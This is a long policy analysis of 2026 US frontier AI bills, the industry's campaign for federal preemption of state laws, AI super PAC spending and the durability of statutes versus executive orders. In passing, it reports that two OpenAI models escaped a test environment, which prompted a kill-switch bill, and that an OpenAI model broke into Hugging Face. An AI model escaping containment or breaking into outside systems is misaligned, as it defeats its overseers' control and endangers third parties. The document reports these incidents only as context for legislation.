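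Congress has overridden a Trump veto that was partly about technology policy. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill, in part because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Members of both parties wanted the rest of that bill, including military pay, and a bill devoted to AI would have no such provisions to attract votes for an override.

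### What the rival sponsors want

The sponsors of the main alternatives disagree about which department should do the work, what companies should have to do, and who could stop a dangerous model.

| Sponsors | Regulator | Main duty | Power to stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner (September bill) | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Meet federal standards, give access before release, report incidents | None reported | No preemption reported |
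| Thune and Klobuchar, with Cruz | Commerce secretary | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Government could block a release, and the company could go to federal court | Federal law overrides state AI laws |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department | Submit advanced models to a testing program | Developers that do not take part may not deploy | No preemption reported |
| Lieu and Moran | Department of Homeland Security | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Department could order emergency action | No preemption reported |
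| Kennedy | No government control of the switch | Build a kill switch | Company decides | No preemption reported |
| Sanders and Casar | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Do not build superintelligence | Permanent ban, with a pause on advanced development | No preemption reported |

The proposal with the strongest backing came from Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Cruz. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that people following the talks considered it the only viable option before 2027. It builds on an AI accountability bill that the Commerce Committee approved in July 2024, which Sen. John Thune's office (2024) said would bring transparency and accountability to the "highest-impact applications of AI".

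The central idea of the Senate negotiators' proposal is a duty of care. Companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could make a developer show that it had taken reasonable precautions, and could send government examiners to test its models, 凤凰网 reported. Such a duty can adapt to new dangers without a new vote in Congress. However, a developer can't be sure in advance what counts as reasonable, and Reuters could not establish how the negotiators would define the word.

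Stan reported that the negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

Companies also influenced the talks. In July the three senators were close to an agreement but put it on hold over disagreements with Anthropic, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which summarized a Punchbowl report. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop models. If its objection was to open-ended power, this is consistent with its support in June for a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. Other developers may have had unreported objections, so Anthropic may not have been the only cause of the delay.

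By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said the group still lacked bipartisan agreement. He said any markup, the committee session where members amend a bill and vote on it, would have to wait for the lame duck, the period between the election and the start of the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). When Cruz blocked Warner's bill that day, he pointed to the group's bill as the alternative.

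*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. The bill, introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying an advanced model, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so its staff already have the clearances and expertise to test for some of the most dangerous knowledge. Hawley argued for codifying existing practice rather than replacing it, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up" so that it would continue.

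Two of the bills center on a kill switch. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced theirs on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to act against a model that might cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the company in control of the switch. He planned to seek unanimous consent for it on September 16 and considered a broader AI law "impossible" before the midterms (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

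Kennedy's version is easier to pass because it gives officials no new power over a company, but that also means it does nothing about a company that refuses to use the switch. Neither kind of switch helps until somebody notices the problem. A developer also cannot shut down stolen or downloaded copies of its model.

The bill that goes furthest, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, which Reason magazine argued in November would make some of today's AI illegal. That month Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

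Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the Thune talks. In September she called for strong federal standards and independent testing, and said she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. By early October she had set out her own framework. In reply, the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argued that a federal law would help only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute".

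A coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 to ask for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal floor (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans but that members disagreed widely within both parties.

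The proposals are also at different stages. The Hawley–Blumenthal, Lieu–Moran and Sanders–Casar bills have full text, as do the FRONTIER Act and Warner's July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). Kennedy's bill and Warner's September bill were far enough along for their sponsors to seek passage, although Warner's did not yet have a number. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had published nothing when their talks stalled. Cantwell's proposal is a framework, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have so far offered an outline of their SAFE AI Act. An outline is easy for a member to endorse because it leaves for later the definitions, penalties and preemption clause that divide Congress.

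### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

Congress had a similar dispute over personal data, involving some of the same people. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2. The bill would have limited what data companies could collect, let individuals sue over some violations, and overridden most state privacy laws. Both no votes came from California Democrats, whose state had the country's strongest privacy law.

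Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker and also a Californian, said that September that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's law, and she never brought it to a vote. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee at the time, withheld her support because she thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. The bill had passed in committee almost unanimously, but it did not reach the floor of either chamber.

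Cantwell tried again in April 2024 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. Their American Privacy Rights Act would also have preempted most state privacy laws and, in exchange, given people broader rights to sue. California's attorney general and fourteen other attorneys general asked Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed instead. Cruz opposed the bill because of the lawsuits it would allow and the power it would give the Federal Trade Commission. Civil rights groups withdrew their support after a June revision removed protections against discrimination. House Republican leaders objected too, and the committee canceled its vote on the bill minutes before the session was to start.

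Preemption was therefore a main point of dispute both times, but the right to sue may have done as much to defeat the 2024 bill. The two issues are connected because a state that gives up its own law wants strong enforcement in return, and many supporters of preemption dislike such enforcement.

Delay made agreement on a federal privacy law harder to reach. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws in the summer of 2022 and about twenty did by the end of 2024, so each new federal bill threatened more state laws, and more members of Congress had a home-state law to defend. Only three states have frontier AI laws, so an agreement on preemption may be easier now than after ten more have passed their own.

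The 2024 bill also suggests that Cantwell's position on AI is negotiable. She was willing to override state privacy laws, including California's, when she thought the federal replacement was strong enough.

### The lame duck and the new Congress

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms and will take over in January 2027, while Trump remains president until January 2029. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which Smith takes as a sign that investors expect AI policy to change, though share prices fall for many reasons. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, despite the industry's spending on the campaign, so the new majority cannot easily claim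 that voters chose a particular AI bill.

The outgoing Congress ends on January 3, and every bill it has not passed expires then. Republicans, who hold 53 Senate seats until that date, have a reason to make a deal while they still control the agenda. But they would need at least seven Democrats to end debate, and those Democrats could get better terms by waiting a month. Cruz and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, had wanted Congress to take up AI in the lame-duck session. Kennedy thought a broad law was unlikely even then. If a bill reaches Trump in the last ten days of the session, not counting Sundays, he can block it by leaving it unsigned, and Congress would have no chance to override him.

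The annual defense bill is the most likely vehicle for a late provision because both parties want it to pass. House leaders tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to it in 2025 but failed. This year's bill was still unfinished on December 3, when Congress was considering including stricter export controls on AI chips, according to The Washington Sun. Congress had not enacted preemption through the defense bill by then.

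In January Cruz will lose the power to schedule the Commerce Committee's sessions, and Cantwell is in line to gain it. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, pointed to Lori Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing on AI, Roll Call reported. Trahan now wants a federal floor, so bills that leave room for state laws should reach a vote more easily in both chambers.

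The bills will still need Republican votes to become law. Democrats and their allies need at least 51 seats to control the Senate, because Vice President Vance would break a tie for his own party. They would then need at most nine Republicans to end debate and at most sixteen to override a veto. In the House, a bare majority of 218 would be 72 votes short of an override. Cruz will also still be able to refuse unanimous consent, as he did against Warner, because any senator can do so, whether in the majority or not.

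A Democratic Senate could abolish the 60-vote requirement by simple majority, as earlier majorities did for nominations. That would achieve little on AI before 2029, because a bill passed with only Democratic votes would still need Trump's signature. A trade is more promising, with Republicans getting some preemption and Democrats getting binding federal duties and an agency to enforce them. The Thune draft already combines the two. Cantwell's record suggests she could accept such a trade, but she and Cruz would have to agree on how much power the federal regulator gets, which they disagreed about in the 2024 privacy debate.

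Committee chairs don't need Cruz or Trump to hold hearings or, under their committees' rules, to subpoena documents and witnesses. A House or Senate committee could demand the unpublished testing framework that officials completed in August, or ask CAISI's staff under oath why the center stopped publishing its results. The administration could resist, and a court fight over a subpoena can take years. Companies have less protection than the White House against such demands, and a committee could subpoena the audit reports that the September accord lets them keep private.

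## The industry's campaign for federal preemption

The Democrats who take over Congress in January will face an industry that has been asking for preemption since early 2025. OpenAI first asked for relief from state law without offering to accept binding federal duties in return, while Anthropic wants strong federal duties in place before Congress overrides state laws. In 2026, donors linked to the two companies took opposite sides in the midterm elections.

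### OpenAI's offer and its later positions

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI action plan should contain. Just Security identified preemption of state AI laws as one of the main themes in the responses.

OpenAI proposed preemption for developers that work with the federal government. In the company's submission of March 13, Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, said this work should be "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute. Officials would set up places to test models, share classified intelligence about threats, and make it easier for participants to win government contracts. Participants would also get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane cited SB 1047, a California bill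 that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, as an example of such regulations.

Lehane said part of the incentive to join should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. He expected federal review to be much better than anything the states could do.

Under this bargain, companies' relief from state law could have outlasted the cooperation they offered in return. A company could stop cooperating whenever it liked, and a later commerce secretary could close the program, whereas preemption, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote, "will require an act of Congress". Congress could have prevented this by protecting companies only while they took part. OpenAI had already agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to its models, so it was already doing part of what it offered. It proposed no federal safety duties to replace the state ones.

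Lehane justified the request by citing 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That number overstates the burden on frontier developers, because most state bills never pass and few of these concerned frontier models.

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI accepted far more regulation. It called for a federal law requiring published safety frameworks, annual independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. OpenAI had also dropped its request for broad liability protection and now opposed "blanket safe harbors". It still wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, which would displace the core of the California, New York and Illinois acts.

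Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan, who marked up the blueprint provision by provision, contrasted this with Anthropic's proposal to let the government block or reverse a deployment.

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and Congress then adopts them nationally. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) urged states to stay close to the common template, warned of "policy creep", and called the Obernolte–Trahan draft a "productive step forward". By September 9, Lehane was more willing to see states go further. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) endorsed four more California bills, on safety assessors, AI auditors, young people's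 use of chatbots, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane wrote that the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some bills it had not endorsed before. He asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned and did not repeat the call for preemption, though he still recommended the June blueprint.

Lehane's explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's incentives had also changed. Three large states had passed frontier laws, so a federal law built on them would add less to OpenAI's costs than in early 2025. An OpenAI model had also just broken into Hugging Face. Lehane now counts SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, but while the bill was pending in August 2025, he asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed a federal testing agreement or the European Union's code of practice.

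### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google asked the White House in March 2025 to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reported. Google also argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* objected that this would free Google from responsibility if someone used its model to create a new pathogen. The column's author disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic.

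Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open models, warning that export controls on them would let Chinese companies set the world's AI standard. Its interest in state law became clearer a few months later, when the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were urging senators to pass the ten-year moratorium.

Microsoft's position is the least clear of the three. While its lobbyists were reportedly supporting the moratorium, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, argued publicly that regulation could help the field advance and that a ban on state rules would hold it back. In September 2026 Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in calling for safety measures, but the call was too general to show whether the company would accept a federal floor or insist on a ceiling.

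Google and Meta also signed the September accord, which did not commit either company to a position on state law.

### Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz

Anthropic also prefers one national standard. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) called a uniform federal approach "preferable to a patchwork of state laws". The company had opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal alternative, and backed SB 53 because Amodei thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

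By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought transparency laws were enough. Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months, and have an outside evaluator publicly review it. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue.

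The framework also sets out ways to block or deter dangerous models without settling on one. In one version, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. The agency might also have to sue before acting, with provisional measures for emergencies. Cruz similarly demanded a role for judges when he objected to Warner's bill in September.

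Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for preemption to be "surgical". The company says Congress should override state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and only on the functions that the federal law takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing. It also says that courts should resolve ambiguity in favor of the states, and that complying with federal law should not give a company immunity from state lawsuits.

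The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has been the most consistent advocate of preemption. In early 2025 it argued that a patchwork of state laws on AI development would interfere with a national strategy. Late that year it published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a nine-part plan under which Congress would regulate how companies develop models and states would police harmful uses. States would keep their laws on consumer protection, civil rights and children, and people could still sue for injuries.

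The plan's model-transparency duties are light. Developers of powerful base models would have to disclose who built a model and when, the period its training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and license terms. A federal office would measure dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help with weapons and evade human control. Developers would not have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or report incidents, so a law based on the plan would remove the main duties in SB 53 without replacing them.

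### Lobbying and campaign committees

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying costs every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million for the same years. Meta, a much larger company with many other interests in Washington, reported about $26 million for 2025. The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but give a single total, so they don't show how much it spent on preemption. They also exclude state lobbying.

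Much larger sums went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, began in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, although OpenAI itself was asking Congress for mandatory rules in September.

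The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress enacts them. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the gift as money to back candidates. In July, Anthropic announced another $20 million and said both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (Anthropic, 2026).

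That restriction has limited effect, because money from Anthropic for the group's policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

Both networks make it hard to see who is paying. In June, Citation Needed's tracker showed that Public First's three super PACs had reported raising $12.9 million and spending $23.3 million. The gap probably exists because committees must report large campaign expenditures within days but can list donors later. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

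Meta concentrated on the states. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reports that the company committed $65 million to state races, and that Meta and Google put $10 million into a committee called California Leads. When Meta announced a national committee for state races in 2025, its vice president Brian Rice said it would back candidates "who embrace AI development", according to *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount*. This is a sensible hedge for a company that dislikes state regulation, because the people who write state laws matter more if Congress never preempts those laws.

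Press totals for this money vary widely, mainly because they count different things. The broadest, from the technology writer Molly White, includes cryptocurrency committees as well as AI ones (*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026). The highest fundraising total is Leading the Future's own, which Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April. Two months later, an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026) used a lower total from federal filings.

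| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spent by crypto and AI super PACs together in the midterms | White |
| $79 million | Spent by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Spent by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries | Sledge |
| Over $140 million | Raised by Leading the Future and affiliated groups by April, by its own account | Axios |
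| Over $75 million | Raised by Leading the Future by June, from federal filings | WYSU |

The first two figures are consistent, since White attributes about $170 million of the $250 million to crypto, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. The two fundraising totals are harder to reconcile. Leading the Future's own figure covers affiliated groups, some of which may not file with the Federal Election Commission, and it may include pledges. The table's spending totals exclude Meta's money for state races.

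### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act. He ran in the June Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. Sledge found that the networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, or about 42 percent of everything they spent in the primaries.

Other reports put the cost higher. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, a total of roughly $23 million. By that count, Public First outspent Leading the Future almost two to one. Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million, and it apparently counted additional groups, because it described the pro-safety side as several super PACs "including" Public First's.

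Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future kept a prominent opponent out of Congress without gaining an ally. Nobody can know whether Bores would have won without the attacks, particularly since they brought him publicity and millions of dollars in support. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...".

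The money may have been meant to deter other state legislators as much as to sway Manhattan's voters. If so, it did not stop Illinois, where Pritzker signed the frontier bill two weeks after the primary. Legislators who hope to run for Congress might still decide not to sponsor similar bills, and nobody could count how often that happens.

### What the money achieved

Both networks backed mostly winning candidates in the primaries. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported, 25 had won by July, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to a press article reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won.

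A committee can build such a record by backing favorites. In April, Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million for three Republicans in reliably Republican districts, two of whom already had Trump's endorsement, Fox News reported. But a seat that is safe in November may have a competitive primary, where outside money can matter. The best example may be from the other side, where Public First spent $1.6 million for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who led by little more than 1,000 votes before a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

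After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. It had $31 million available in July, and Axios expected its biggest spending to come in the fall (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Stan reported that it then spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Just before the vote, Sledge calculated that contested general-election races had received only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending. Campaign finance experts told him that the committees had realized how unpopular the industry was.

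Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline."

Public First's candidates reportedly won 10 of 17 races in November, a rate well below its record in the primaries, but neither rate measures influence unless safe races are excluded. The network called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates the results, because Democrats won both chambers for many reasons, and most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost.

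White counted competitive races separately from safe ones. Of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine. This is mostly a finding about crypto. Crypto and AI committees together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) later put crypto's unsuccessful spending in competitive general elections at $69.5 million. The same article shows how easily safe seats can inflate a committee's success rate. Fairshake, the main crypto network, claimed a rate of about 92 percent, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

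The spending has so far failed to get preemption from Congress. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and a member of Congress facing a close primary in 2028 may remember what it spent against Bores.

The election is also weak evidence of what voters think of preemption. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that opposition to data centers had influenced important races, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But someone can oppose a nearby data center and have no view on whether California or the federal government should regulate model testing. In 2025 the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption, commissioned a YouGov poll in which far more voters opposed blocking state AI laws than supported it. Even if that result is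 accurate, it doesn't show how voters would judge a strong federal law that replaced the state laws.

### The case for preemption and the charge of capture

The best arguments for preemption do not depend on the interests of the companies that make them. Models cross state lines as soon as developers release them, and Congress has often set one standard for a national market. Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it prepared a lasting framework. *Preemption, Explained*, from a16z, argued that conflicting state rules hurt start-ups more than large platforms. However, the frontier acts largely spare small companies.

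Lehane made a different argument in July, that states lack the classified systems and technical experts needed to review dangerous models. He is probably right about most states. But the frontier laws mainly require companies to write plans and report incidents, and a state can enforce those requirements without testing models itself. His argument supports federal testing more than it supports removing state reporting duties.

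After the moratorium failed, participants in the debate settled on a rule of no preemption without a national framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026). The rule leaves open how demanding the framework must be, so Andreessen Horowitz's short list of disclosures and Anthropic's audited risk reports would both count. Some advocates of regulation are willing to bargain. In Fortune (2026), a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for a federal law, warned Congress not to let the dispute over preemption derail legislation the country needs.

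Critics of the campaign see regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. When the White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, called it "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", as Common Dreams reported. The text contains some evidence for the charge. Its protection for developers whose models other people misuse resembles Google's request of a year earlier, and its ban on state regulation of AI development resembles Andreessen Horowitz's plan. The resemblance doesn't prove that companies wrote the framework, because an administration that already disliked regulation could have reached the same conclusions. Either way, the White House recommended much of what the companies wanted, although Congress has not enacted it.

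Anthropic faced the same accusation from the other side in October 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the company was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy" by spreading fear. The theory is that an established developer benefits from rules that are expensive for newcomers. Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for businesses with less than $500 million in revenue.

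The exemption is a good answer for small start-ups but a less complete one for large rivals. Anthropic already publishes safety frameworks and detailed reports on its models, so a law requiring them would burden it less than a competitor that had not started. But Anthropic's proposal would also expose it to fines based on global revenue and let the government stop its models, both real burdens for a frontier developer. OpenAI's June blueprint would be less demanding for OpenAI on this point, because CAISI could never block a release.

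Anthropic's proposal is also weaker than New York and Illinois law on incident reporting. It would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while those states give them 72 hours. A federal law could therefore meet Anthropic's conditions for preemption and still loosen the two states' deadlines.

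## Earlier technology rules that outlasted a president, and some that did not hold

Both sides in the fight over preemption assume that an act of Congress would last longer than any executive action. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) makes the same argument about AI rules in general, finding that rights to challenge an automated decision lasted when a statute created them and were easy to revoke when an executive order did. But two of its own examples show that legal form alone does not determine whether a rule holds. Some transparency duties set by executive action persisted from one administration to the next, while the European Union postponed its statutory duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems until December 2, 2027.

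### How often orders and statutes are undone

Most executive orders are never formally revoked. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021, extending a dataset built for *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017), a study of how long orders last. Apart from ceremonial orders, such as those closing offices for holidays, 74 percent were never revoked. An order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

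An order's survival also depends on what it does. Some orders commit or give away government property or staff, for example by selling land or declassifying records. Presidents later revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the rest. Revoking such an order often achieves little because nobody can reverse its effects. In 2015 Obama issued an order recalling grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles from local police forces. Trump revoked it in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped most of the equipment, and soldiers in Michigan had destroyed that state's vehicles in target practice. In his AI order, Biden mostly asked for reports, rules and guidance, which a successor can stop more easily.

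The historical averages also understate the risk to a prominent order today. Within a year of returning to office, Trump had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or nearly two thirds, according to The Washington Times (2026). Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* called the pace unprecedented in modern times and counted 67 revocations in the order that also ended Biden's AI policy. Most orders since 1937 dealt with routine business that no later president cared about. When the parties care about an order, it can change with every transfer of power. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes a 1992 order that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush reversed Clinton, and Obama reversed Bush.

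Congress repeals major laws less often. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) counts 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012, about two every three years. Ragusa and Birkhead searched old newspapers and reference books because no official list of repeals exists. They found that repeal was most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently taken power after a long time in the minority.

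An earlier study by Ragusa, which the political science blog Good Authority summarized, tracked landmark statutes from 1951 to 2006 and counted a law as repealed if Congress removed at least one major provision. The risk of repeal rose to about 13 percent per two-year Congress around a law's tenth year, then fell to perhaps 3 percent after 40 years. At the peak rate, a law had about a 24 percent chance of losing a major provision during a presidential term, which spans two Congresses.

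That is more than double the 11 percent risk for executive orders, but it doesn't mean orders are safer. A landmark law has many provisions to lose, and most of the law usually survives the loss of one. Lowande and Poznansky noted that researchers had not explicitly compared the durability of the two kinds of policy. Statutes plausibly last longer, but these numbers can't confirm it.

Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* argues that laws are hard to repeal mainly because a repeal offers legislators little to trade, whereas the sponsors of a new law can add something for almost every member whose vote they need. The people who benefit from a law also organize to defend it. Ragusa thought that two of Biden's statutes, the CHIPS and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, had a good chance of surviving the Republican Congress elected in 2024. CHIPS, which funds semiconductor factories, did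 survive, but Congress ended many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy tax credits early, in the same 2025 budget bill from which senators removed the AI moratorium. CHIPS had passed with votes from both parties, while Democrats had passed the Inflation Reduction Act alone. An AI law passed by only one party would be similarly vulnerable.

The best evidence that passing a law has a lasting effect comes from state ballots. *How long do policy changes matter?* compares more than 800 proposals that narrowly passed or narrowly failed in state referendums since 1900. The two groups should have been about equally popular, so later differences between them probably result from the vote. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Smaller samples of congressional legislation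 show a similar pattern, though failed federal bills often passed later in a weaker form.

The study's explanation is that people stop paying attention to a policy once the vote is over. It found that policies that had received more news coverage persisted less. Frontier AI is unlikely to drop out of the news soon, so inattention would probably protect a frontier AI law less than it protects a typical statute.

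### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

One of the most successful technology standards of recent decades began with an executive order. In August 2012, a bill on security standards for power, water and other critical infrastructure fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. On February 12, 2013, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which gave NIST a year to write a voluntary framework instead. NIST held five workshops around the country with companies, academics and officials, and published the first version exactly one year after the order.

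The framework sorts a company's security work into five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them, and recovering. Under each function it lists results to aim for, such as keeping an inventory of devices, and refers readers to existing technical standards for the details. A company describes its current security and the security it wants, then plans how to close the gap, but the framework sets no passing grade.

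In December 2014 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which told NIST to support voluntary, industry-led security standards on an ongoing basis. It also barred federal and state agencies from regulating companies with information those companies gave NIST for this work. The act did not require companies to use NIST's cybersecurity framework, but in May 2017 Trump's Executive Order 13800 required every federal agency to use it. NIST revised the framework under Trump in April 2018 and again under Biden in February 2024, when it added a sixth function on how an organization governs its cyber risks.

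Many organizations use the framework, but nobody has a reliable count. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30 percent of American organizations used it in 2015 and forecast 50 percent by 2020. In a 2016 survey of 338 security professionals for the software company Tenable, 29 percent said their organizations had adopted it. NIST has reported more than two million downloads from over 185 countries, but downloads indicate interest more than use. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials had determined the extent of adoption in only three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. None of these figures measures how many attacks the framework has prevented.

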